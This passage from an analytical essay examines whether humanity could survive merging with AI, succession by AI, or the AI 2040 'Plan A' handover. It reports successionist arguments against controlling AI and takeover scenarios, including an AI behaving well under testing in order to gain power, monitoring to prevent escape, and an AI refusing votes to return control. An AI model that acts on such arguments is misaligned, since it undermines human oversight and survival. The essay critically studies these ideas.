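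A company could copy the AI half of its best worker as easily as Hanson's employers copy ems, but it couldn't copy the human half. If one person supervised all the copies, after ten doublings she would have 1,024 of them and only 56 seconds for each in a 16-hour day. She would also need food and a home. The company could save money by removing her, much as Bostrom's uploads save money by replacing parts of their minds with rented modules.

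Chess is a partial precedent for merging with machines. In "freestyle" tournaments in 2005, people working with chess programs could beat strong programs playing alone. Programs have since become so good that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programs don't need people to decide what they should aim for.

Hybrids may keep their biological part to set their goals. If a person spent an hour a day setting goals and the AI sat idle while she thought, the hybrid would lose only about 4 percent of its working time. Choosing at ten bits a second would also be fast enough, since she could pick one of about 1,000 options every second. Our own brains are arranged somewhat like this, with older regions involved in hunger and fear still directing much of what the more capable cortex does.

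But the cortex cannot run without the rest of the brain. An AI could learn what its human partner usually wants and stop asking her. Even if it kept asking, she would depend on it to describe the options, and it could influence her choice through those descriptions. Her goals are therefore a good reason to keep her only if the AI cares about what she would choose now, not just a record of what she chose before.

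The law could also make the biological part valuable. Every British company must have at least one human director. If only biological humans could own property, a hybrid that discarded its human part would lose everything it owned. The AI would then have a strong reason to keep the person alive, but little reason to listen to her. In the 1990s, a few residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, were each directors of more than a thousand companies, far too many to run. The human part of a hybrid might live comfortably in the same way, signing whatever the AI put in front of her. She would survive, and people like her could keep the species going, but they would have lost control.

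Governments could go further and ban AIs that have no human partner, so that hybrids competed only with one another. The law would also have to require the human partner to make real decisions, or the Sark problem would return. Enforcing the ban would mean finding and stopping every unpartnered AI, which might be about as hard as stopping people from building dangerous AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would take an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion, and expresses hope that a fusion of people and machines will help humanity keep its grasp on the world instead. But if hybrids can last only while unpartnered AIs are banned, merging doesn't avoid the surveillance.

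### When a hybrid stops being a biological human

A hypothetical woman, Leila, merges in four steps:

1. At 30, she gets an implant that lets her control a computer.
2. At 40, an AI connected to the implant starts doing nine-tenths of her planning and remembering.
3. From 60, surgeons replace 5 percent of her neurons each year with artificial ones, until none are left at 80.
4. At 90, she exchanges the rest of her body for an artificial one.

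Leila is a biological human at 30 but not after 90. She stops being one at 40 if what matters is where most of her thinking happens, at 70 if it is whether most of her brain is organic, and at 90 if a living human body is enough. None of these tests is obviously right. Even if we choose the second, it is hard to believe that one neuron at 70 makes the difference.

The example also shows that adding machines is different from replacing organic parts. At 59, Leila has lost neurons only to ageing, and this would be true even if the AI did 99.9 percent of her thinking. She still has an organic body and brain, so she is fully a biological human by the definition used so far. Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence will dwarf human intelligence could therefore come true without ending the species. Only the later steps, which competition might encourage, put the species at risk.

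*Homo sapiens* evolved so gradually that no mother gave birth to a child of a different species. There was therefore no first human, even though there were once no humans and now there are eight billion. The species could end just as gradually, with no single day on which it ceased to exist.

We don't need a sharp answer to describe what happened to Leila, since we can list which parts she had at each age. But laws need a line, such as the voting age, which most countries set at 18 although nobody grows up overnight. A treaty that reserved land for biological humans would have to define them just as arbitrarily. The safest definition would include anyone with a living human body, because people wrongly excluded could lose their homes. The age of 60 also matters in practice, because until then Leila could disconnect the AI and go back to thinking for herself, perhaps badly at first, whereas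 afterward she could not get her old neurons back.

Leila's own status matters less to the survival of the species than whether she has children. A baby born to her at 35 would have no implant. If every adult merged at 40 but enough of them had children first, there would always be young biological humans, however much their parents changed.

### Whether a chosen merge is a form of extinction

In the Truthdig article, Torres argues that the merge is itself a kind of extinction, because a superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so Altman's single team requires humans to become digital. *Homo sapiens* would then disappear under a plan meant to save it. The Nation (2026) similarly concludes that Altman doesn't expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

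This goes further than what Altman wrote. He mentions electrodes and friendship with chatbots, neither of which takes away anyone's body. The charge fits better if competition later removes the biological part, whether or not Altman wants that. It also applies to people who would welcome the final steps of Leila's story.

Transhumanists answer that a change people choose for themselves is not death. A girl who grows into an old woman changes her body, her beliefs and most of her habits, and nobody thinks the girl was killed. Likewise, they argue, if someone lives through each step of merging with machines, there is no victim. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil adds that trying to go beyond our limits is what makes us human, so a merged civilisation would still be human.

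The first part of this answer is reasonable if you accept that a person can survive having their neurons replaced. But it is about individuals, and Torres is talking about a species. Eight billion people could all survive a merge and still be the last members of *Homo sapiens*. Kurzweil's definition avoids that result only by being so broad that it would also count an AI that killed everyone and then set out to explore the galaxy as human, because that AI would be trying to go beyond its limits.

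The choice might not be very free, either. If employers hired only people with implants, anyone without savings would have to merge or go hungry. Parents might choose implants for their children because every other child in the class had them. These workers and parents could all have good reason to go ahead even if they would prefer a world in which nobody had merged.

Some people would probably refuse to merge. If 1 percent did, about 80 million biological humans would remain, far more than the species needs to survive. They would live alongside much cleverer neighbours who might want the same land. By Altman's reasoning, that would lead to a conflict, and those who had refused would be the weaker side.

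## AI successors: whether humanity could survive through its creations

Successionists would accept a future whose inhabitants, unlike people who survived by merging with machines, had never been human. They hope for AI successors, meaning AIs that are not copies of any person but that people could regard as humanity's heirs. Some successionists expect these heirs to be so much better than us that we should make way for them, even if that means our species dies out.

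### What would make a successor worthy

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on this idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

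Faggella wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would rather have it decide the future than decide it themselves. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. If AI could carry the flame much further, and enjoy kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it. In his own essays, he mainly requires that a worthy successor be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and new forms of itself, which he calls autopoiesis.

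Scott Alexander sets somewhat different conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were clearly many individuals rather than one hive mind, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to study physics, since even a paperclip maximizer needs better machines, but it may have no reason to make music.

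People could check some of this before handing anything over, but each check leaves an important question open.

| Quality | What people could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Whether the AI describes experiences, and how its parts affect one another | Whether it has any experiences |
| New abilities | Whether it solves problems that its makers could not | Whether the abilities it develops later will be worth having |
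| Separate individuals | Whether copies keep their own memories and disagree | Whether they would stay separate without people |
| Art and curiosity | Whether it makes and studies things that nobody asked for | Whether it is only imitating people |

Consciousness is the hardest to check. Behaviour cannot settle whether an upload is conscious, and there would be even less evidence that an AI successor is, because it need not be organised like a brain. An AI trained on millions of love letters can write a moving one whether or not it feels anything.

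The tests would also take place while people still held power, when an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of every 100 AIs people might build would be worthy, and that a test passes all 5 but also a tenth of the other 95. About 14 or 15 would pass, and only about a third of those would be worthy. Nobody could withdraw an unworthy successor after the last human had died.

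Some of Faggella's guests on his podcast, The Trajectory, would accept less than his full list. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, appears in an episode called *If they're conscious, we should step aside*. He thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance to start a far more varied future, not losing our species. The title of Scott Aaronson's episode, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, describes a more cautious hope that AI will develop human values further without substituting its own.

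### Whether succession is inevitable

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks people have little choice about whether succession happens. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in 2025:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
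3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first step is meant to rule out a decision to stop, but rival governments can agree to hold back a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. AI research is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, so this example weakens Sutton's step but doesn't refute it.

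The fourth step in Sutton's argument fits the history of species better than the history of people. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and decide where chimpanzees may live, but the cleverest humans rarely run countries. The gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and us would probably be larger than the gap between a physicist and a president, which supports Sutton. Yet a superintelligence might not want power, or its makers might succeed in limiting what it can do. Even if each of the four steps had a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, all four would have a 66 percent chance, which would make succession likely but not "inevitable".

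He predicts succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans", so a world run by hybrids would fulfil his prediction. The prediction is also only about power, and biological humans could live on comfortably after losing it, as they do in some scenarios of gradual disempowerment.

Even if succession is inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still treat patients. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it because he sees it as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves.

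He also thinks humanity's record is fairly bad, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have felt the same way about the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. This is a good reply, because a poor record is a reason to want change but doesn't favor any particular alternative.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that people should not resist succession. That advice doesn't follow from his four steps either. If people can influence when a successor arrives or what it is like, giving up would waste that influence. If enough people gave up because they thought resistance was pointless, they would help make the prediction come true.

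### Whether AIs would be our children

Moravec, who expected people to enjoy a long retirement before machines took the Earth, called those machines "mind children". Parents usually hope their children will do better than they did, and don't see it as a disaster when the children take over the family business. Sutton uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

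Robin Hanson, who forecast the economy of emulations, has developed the comparison in a series of essays since 2023. He argues that AIs would be our descendants because they would come out of our civilisation, learn from it and inherit many of its habits. A devout farmer from 1500 might be horrified by how his descendants live today, and our own biological descendants may change enough to seem just as strange to us. Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, and that people should show artificial descendants some of the tolerance they would show biological ones.

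Hanson is right that banning AI would not preserve today's values forever. But people can accept strange descendants and still reject murderous ones. Patel made this point to Sutton by noting that the Nazis were human. If we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about giving them power, however closely related to us they were.

The comparison also fails in another way. Children take over from parents who would have died anyway, and they usually have children of their own. An AI that replaced humanity would take the place of those children and grandchildren too. If a couple left their farm to a gifted stranger and sent their own children away with nothing, few people would praise them for caring about the next generation. The comparison with parents supports accepting AIs as additional descendants, but it gives no reason to let them replace our human ones.

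Parents can do without Sutton's button because a toddler cannot destroy a city. They also know roughly what to expect because billions of children have grown up before theirs, whereas nobody has raised a superintelligence.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should arrange our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings. His argument doesn't rely on inevitability or kinship. He reasons roughly that if we can make the world much better for future generations with a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do so. He adds that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever bodies and minds we choose, and that we could design them to have much better lives than ours.

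Artificial beings could replace humans without anyone being killed, since people could stop having children. Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion beings at a time, and a human life is worth 50 points on some scale of wellbeing while an artificial life is worth 90. Replacing 10 billion humans with artificial beings would raise the total from 500 billion points to 900 billion.

This result depends on the artificial beings having nowhere else to live. If they could settle a million places as large as the Earth and left the Earth to humans, they would give up only 400 billion points out of 900,000 trillion, less than one part in two million. Shiller's argument would still be a strong reason to create such beings, but a very weak reason to remove humans. Someone who wanted the highest possible total would remove us anyway, just as the AI that counts stars would refuse to wait a month to save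 eight billion people.

It is also unclear who would benefit. Failing to create an artificial being does not leave it worse off, because it never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson made the general point that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Shiller could answer that some generation will exist in any case, and that we should prefer the better-off one. Most people would accept this about a couple who could wait a few months and have a healthier child. But that couple would still have a child of their own, and they would give up little by waiting. Under Shiller's proposal, people would have no children at all, and many would not consider that a small sacrifice.

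The same reasoning would apply again as soon as somebody designed a being with a life worth 95 points. The successors would have to make way for successors of their own, and no population could count on keeping its home.

Voluntary extinction probably wouldn't work. Suppose 99 percent of people agreed to have no children, while the other 1 percent refused and had three per couple. The 80 million who refused would become about 4.6 billion within ten generations, or roughly 300 years. Extinction would require somebody to stop them from having children. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary. A voluntary replacement would almost certainly leave some biological humans alive.

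### AIs with goals of their own

Shiller's artificial beings have traits that people chose for them. Paul Christiano instead considered unaligned AI, which doesn't try to do what people want, in his 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* He calls such an AI a good successor if we should still be happy for it to take over the future and pursue its own aims.

Christiano separates whether an AI would be a good successor from whether it deserves sympathy. If an AI can suffer, we have a reason not to hurt it, but it could still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. We make the same distinction with people. A stranger in pain deserves help whether or not he should run the country. Christiano worries that people will forget this distinction when AIs become appealing company.

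A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* calls it crazy to want to replace every human with a copy of an existing model, partly because the copies could not keep themselves running. But the reader can imagine people falling for a later model that seems compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Their motive would be that they liked it better than most humans, whereas Shiller adds up wellbeing across the cosmos. Liking an AI is a reason to befriend it and perhaps give it rights, but it is little evidence of what a civilisation of its copies would do after a thousand years alone.

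Christiano's question matters in practice because a good successor could serve as a fallback. If people were about to lose control of AI whatever they did, it would be better to lose it to an AI that would do something worthwhile. Even some critics of successionism accept this. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that people should try to build a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but she objects to choosing a successor when humanity could have survived.

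### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Shiller treats future generations as places where wellbeing can occur, so a generation with more of it is better. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick compares this kind of reason for keeping humanity going with another, which is that humanity may have final value, meaning value for its own sake and not merely as a means to something else, such as happy lives.

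Things with final value are hard to replace. If a museum burned a Vermeer to make room for two better paintings, visitors might enjoy the new ones more, but the museum would still have destroyed something it should have kept. If humanity is valuable in this way, creating a larger number of happier minds would not simply cancel out the loss of humanity.

Frick's view explains why someone might want humans to continue without expecting them to be the happiest or cleverest beings available. It leaves open whether humanity must stay biological to keep its value, and how much we should sacrifice for its survival. Even something with final value may have to be given up, as when a museum lets a painting burn to save a visitor. If a civilisation of conscious AIs existed, it might have final value too, and the natural conclusion would be to look after both it and humanity.

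Panickssery's preference is more personal. She would rather have actual human descendants spread over the planets, even if an advanced AI could do so faster and produce more total wellbeing. She doesn't say that a neutral observer would have to agree.

Some readers objected that she presumably approves of apes having evolved into humans, so she should also approve of an accurate simulation that takes humans through a similar change much faster. But being glad of an outcome doesn't commit us to wanting the same thing to happen again. A woman may exist only because a war drove her father to the town where he met her mother, and she can be glad to be alive without wishing for another war. Our ape ancestors also had no reason to hope that humans would replace them, and they would hardly have been wrong to prefer their own young.

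### Whether this preference is speciesism

Critics of such a preference often call it speciesism. Peter Singer popularized the term in the 1970s for giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species, which he compared to racism. Vox recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page used the word against Elon Musk in 2015. During their argument at Musk's birthday party, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to physicist Max Tegmark, who is quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

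The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a conscious AI's pain matters less than equal human pain just because the AI is not human. But people can want humans to continue without believing that. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking it better than English, and can learn English too.

Equal treatment also protects humans. If humans and conscious AIs have the same right not to be killed, AIs may not kill humans to make room for happier AIs. A successionist who would allow this must either rank AIs above humans, which looks like speciesism in reverse, or hold that only total wellbeing counts. The second view isn't speciesist, but it would also allow a government to kill its citizens to make room for happier humans, which most people would find appalling.

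Ranking humans against AIs is harder to avoid when both already exist and only one group can be saved. Suppose a failing power station can either keep 1,000 people warm through the winter or keep 10,000 conscious AIs running, and the AIs could never be restarted. Someone who saved the people would need a reason for putting the smaller group first. They might appeal to loyalty, as parents do when they save their own child before two strangers. Philosophers dispute whether loyalty to a species is as respectable as loyalty to a child. But someone can want there to be humans in the future without taking a position on which group to save here.

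Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that we don't have to believe humans matter to the universe, because nothing does. Things matter to someone, and humans matter to us. His argument directly challenges Faggella, who told his audience to ask "the cosmic questions", and Sutton, who invites people to take the universe's point of view. If Williams is right, the universe has no point of view, and people who claim to speak for it are expressing their own preferences, as everyone does.

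Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who study humanity carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. A human might find no mistake in their reasoning and still refuse to help them. Williams thought the right question for a human who did help was "Which side are you on?"

A racist could ask the same thing. Williams's answer was that racists seldom offer race alone as a reason and usually add false claims about how stupid or dangerous other people are, which suggests they feel that race isn't enough. By contrast, most people think "she is a human being" is a good enough reason to help a stranger. This answer is only partly convincing, because no other beings have yet been able to complain that the reason leaves them out. If conscious AIs lived among us, "one of us" might come to include them. Williams makes a good case that people need no cosmic justification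 for wanting a future for their own kind, but a weaker one for favouring that kind at the expense of others.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines both dangers in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He doesn't want people to treat AIs as monsters simply because they are unfamiliar. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers. Treadwell loved the bears and was gentle with them, yet in 2003 one killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

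Carlsmith responds to Hanson by distinguishing differences in values from violations of other people's boundaries. We might find an AI neighbour odd for filling its garden with paperclips and still leave it alone, but we would object if it killed a family for the iron in their blood, just as we would if a human did. So the main objection to an AI wiping out humanity doesn't depend on the AI's species.

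Some people who worry about AI believe that slightly wrong values are enough to ruin the future. Carlsmith also argues that if this is true, then by each person's standards most other people would ruin the future if they had complete control of it, because humans' values differ too. This is a reason to doubt any search for a single worthy successor. A sole successor would have to be nearly perfect, and nobody could correct it, whereas beings who share power can tolerate one another's faults.

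### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that successionism spreads because it eases people's discomfort about advanced AI. People who build advanced AI want to see themselves as heroes, but many of them also believe that it might kill everyone. They may be sad that machines will outdo them, and they don't want to be remembered for holding back progress or mistreating a new kind of mind. According to Kulveit, the discomfort grows as advanced AI gets closer, and people look for a story that makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and promises a good future.

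Successionism holds that AI is humanity's rightful heir. On this view, AI's builders are bringing a better being into the world, and human extinction is a sad but noble part of the plan. Kulveit thinks successionism draws on existing ideas that belittle humans, give AIs a claim to succeed us, or make our obsolescence look like destiny. He also recognises that it is one of the less common ways for builders to justify dangerous work. They can more easily say that the danger is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first.

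Kulveit's account doesn't show that successionism is wrong. An idea can comfort people and still be true, and humans have an equally obvious motive for believing that humans should continue. The account is more useful as a warning to people working on AI who find successionism attractive, since they have a reason to check their arguments more carefully.

The motives of these people matter because there are so few of them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks only a few people believe that humans should get out of AI's way, but that they hold positions of great influence. The writer Jasmine Sun similarly told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that the personal beliefs of the small group with the technical skill to build the most advanced AI could help decide things for the whole of civilisation.

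Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that calls for developing AI as fast as possible, has been open about its successionist leanings since 2022. Vox reports that its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Several well-known investors have praised the movement, but that doesn't show that they want humans to die out. Many seem to like it mainly because it opposes regulation.

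### Musk's "bootloader" and the meaning of the label

In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. The post caused a stir because Musk had taken the opposite side from Page in their 2015 argument. In 2014, he had written that he hoped humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence, though he thought it increasingly likely that they were.

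*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read it as a claim that people are building a successor species. These are natural readings, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the system is running. But Musk didn't write that humans should die out, and someone could think humanity had succeeded by spreading superintelligence and still want humans to enjoy the result. In December, Musk said he wanted both humans and AI to flourish, which fits the milder reading but leaves open what he would choose if only one could.

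In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres thinks the attention to AI successionists hides a larger group that also wants posthumans to take over from biological humans. AI successionists would let wholly new machines displace us, while the larger group wants the posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves, created through uploading or merging with machines. Members of this group may strongly oppose AI successionism, but *Homo sapiens* could disappear under their plans as well.

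Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". Some members of the second group say they want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this implausible, arguing that posthumans would have no use for us and that we would be using resources they could put to other purposes.

Torres is right that a journalist who asks only about AI successors will miss other plans with the same result for the species. But the word "pro-extinctionist" is less fair to people who hold the coexistence view. Someone who supports a new motorway and wrongly believes it will spare a village is mistaken, but does not want to destroy the village. The prediction that coexistence would fail is also uncertain, because posthumans, like AIs after a takeover, might be able to spare humans while giving up very little.

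"Handoverism", a word that came into use in late 2026, means planning to let AIs take charge of the world with humans still living in it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts that Amodei, the company's head, denied wanting people to "surrender human free will". A handover of this kind would end human control, but would not by itself replace humans.

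### What the public thinks

Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want digital posthumans to take over. No worldwide survey supports this figure, but smaller surveys suggest that the claim is broadly right.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students, to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Nearly everyone agrees that killing 100 percent is worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent, or between 80 and 100 percent.

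Fewer than a quarter of those who read only this description thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was bigger. Most seem to have been thinking of the people who would die rather than the future that would be lost. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when participants read that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than today's world in every conceivable way.

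The infertility version comes closest to what Shiller proposes. Responses to it suggest that many people see the end of the species as a serious loss even if everyone alive lives out a normal life. But the scenario included no successor, and some of these people might have been less troubled if conscious, kind AIs were going to succeed humanity.

Surveys show that people are wary of AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, about 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A person could give either answer out of fear for their job or family, without having any view on whether AI could be humanity's successor.

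*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a more recent poll, in which Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans and found that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. These opinions probably depend heavily on how the future is described, as opinions did in the study of extinction. Majorities are also sometimes wrong about morality, so polls can't show whether replacement would be bad. They are more relevant to whether anyone has the right to bring it about, because a few thousand developers who replaced everyone would be making that decision for people who mostly hadn't agreed to it.

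### Leaving heirs and surviving

A species can have heirs without surviving, just as a woman who leaves her house to her niece has an heir but does not survive. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* makes a similar point about the philosopher Toby Ord's promise that trillions of years lie ahead of us. It objects to the word "us", because human bodies need air, water and food and could not reach other galaxies. Whoever does reach them may owe a great deal to humanity without being part of it.

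If AI successors replaced everyone, only human values could survive, and whether they did would depend partly on how the successors took over. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and no human would be left to decide anything. The people alive at the time would not live on in the successors, since the successors would not be copies of anyone.

In one possible future, AIs live alongside people for a thousand years. They go to the same schools, argue about the same books and look after people who grow old. Humans gradually choose to have fewer children, until no humans are left. In another future, equally cultured AIs kill everyone in a week and then found the same kinds of schools and orchestras. A visitor who arrived later might not be able to tell the two civilisations apart. But most humans care above all that particular people live, such as their children and friends. AIs that killed those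 people would have rejected what we value most, even if they kept our music.

In the peaceful future, humanity could arguably survive in a further sense. A university can remain the same university after all its members have been replaced, because the old members admit and teach the new ones. If "humanity" means a civilisation, and AIs joined it in the same way before the last humans died, then that civilisation might have continued without interruption. Someone who uses "humanity" to mean the species would call the same events an extinction.

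The researcher who expected the human spirit to live on in AIs was relying on a much weaker connection, that they had learned from human text. Latin and Sumerian illustrate the difference. Latin never had a last speaker in the ordinary sense, because it turned into Italian, Spanish and French while each generation could still talk to its parents. Sumerian died out as a spoken language about four thousand years ago, but Babylonian scribes, whose own language was unrelated, went on copying and composing Sumerian texts for nearly two thousand years. The scribes preserved a great deal and were in a real sense the heirs of Sumer, but Sumerian was no longer anyone's mother tongue. AIs that had only read about us would be in the same position as those scribes.

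## AI 2040 and other plans that keep a place for biological humans

AIs could also inherit most of the future while humans are still alive. Some writers propose setting aside land, income or rights for biological humans before superintelligence arrives. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, the recommended scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ryan Greenblatt, who also estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill, wrote the scenario with five others.

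### Ten extra years

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it does intend to predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario but is not a named author, describes the delay in *Introducing Plan A*. Companies keep training AIs in inspected data centres, under a limit on ability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Guards and other AIs watch these systems closely enough that even a disloyal one should not be able to escape. The AIs then spend years working out how to build a superintelligence that people can trust. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say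 the decade is also for spreading AI's power widely and keeping "the whole thing reversible".

Alexander gives several reasons to expect that the agreement would not last, so a longer delay might not be safer. Russia and the United States had nuclear arms treaties for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Even if inspectors found 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips, a government that hid the other 1.5 percent could build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods also improve, so a small laboratory could eventually do what now takes a data centre the size of a city.

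According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

### The citizen's dividend

By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The others live on what Plan A calls a "citizen's dividend". Alexander puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The dividend grows so fast because the government ties it to how much computing power the economy produces. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia gives a 2035 figure of about $1 million per American in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

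Paying $1.6 million a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $540 trillion a year, more than 15 times what the US economy produces now. This would be possible only if the economy grows as fast as the plan predicts. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the scenario's economic argument is weak even if one accepts its forecasts about technology.

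People could live well on much less. If growth were a hundredth of the forecast, wealth would still double. But a government that no longer needs its citizens might stop paying the dividend.

The roughly four-fifths of humanity who live outside the two leading countries would have a weaker claim. Alexander writes that other countries would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but that this "isn't strictly necessary", because they have little power to affect the outcome. The project seems to expect their people to receive a great deal, given its 200-fold figure for the average person, but they would be relying on the goodwill of two governments.

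### What would happen to the Earth

Plan A confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the governments monitor. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay by a reader of the scenario, says that 99 percent of the Plan A world becomes "preserves", while many people move into arcologies, very large buildings or dense districts that hold whole towns. Governments now protect about 18 percent of land and are struggling to reach 30 percent by 2030.

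There is enough room for biological humans. At the density of Manhattan, 8.3 billion people would fit into an area the size of Italy, about 0.2 percent of the world's land. Feeding them would be harder, because most farms would have to move indoors.

The essay raises the question of why people would leave their homes. They might go because jobs and services had gone, leaving paths and old buildings to decay. Or governments might negotiate their departure, and somebody would have to decide what to do about those who refused. A commenter offers a milder reading, in which a preserve is any ordinary town where zoning rules keep development slow, so most people could stay where they are. The difference matters to anyone who wants biological humans to keep their own communities, because a farming village would survive under the milder reading but might not under the other.

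Limits on land would not be enough to protect the Earth. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that if energy use on the planet also grew 200-fold, waste heat alone would eventually warm it by about 2.4 °C. The zones would therefore need a limit on heat too, or the factories would have to move into space.

### Handing over the "sovereignty layer"

In Plan A, humans give AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Aligned here means that the AIs reliably want what people want them to want. Humans keep the "policy layer". An American president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. ITmedia describes the change as a transfer of control over infrastructure and the armed forces.

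Alexander's reason is that once the AIs are trustworthy, the remaining dangers come from people, who might start a war, seize power or cheat on the agreement. The transfer also reduces the need to hurry. In the scenario, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after 2040, but Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story and they should take until 2100 if they need to. Superintelligences would then plan humanity's future in consultation with human governments.

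The line between the policy layer and the sovereignty layer is hard to draw. A sugar tax is plainly policy and a nuclear launch is plainly sovereignty, but a vote by a large majority to shut down the data centres or take back the missiles is harder to classify. If the AI obeys such votes, a faction that captured one election could take the missiles too, which the transfer was supposed to prevent. If it refuses, humans have permanently lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki count handing decisions to machines as disempowerment only when people can no longer take them back, so by their test, whether the transfer disempowers humans depends on whether the AI would obey.

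A slow procedure might help, because coups usually take days. For example, an AI could agree to return control after three votes held ten years apart. People would still have to trust the AI to keep that agreement if the third vote went against it.

### Claims on galaxies

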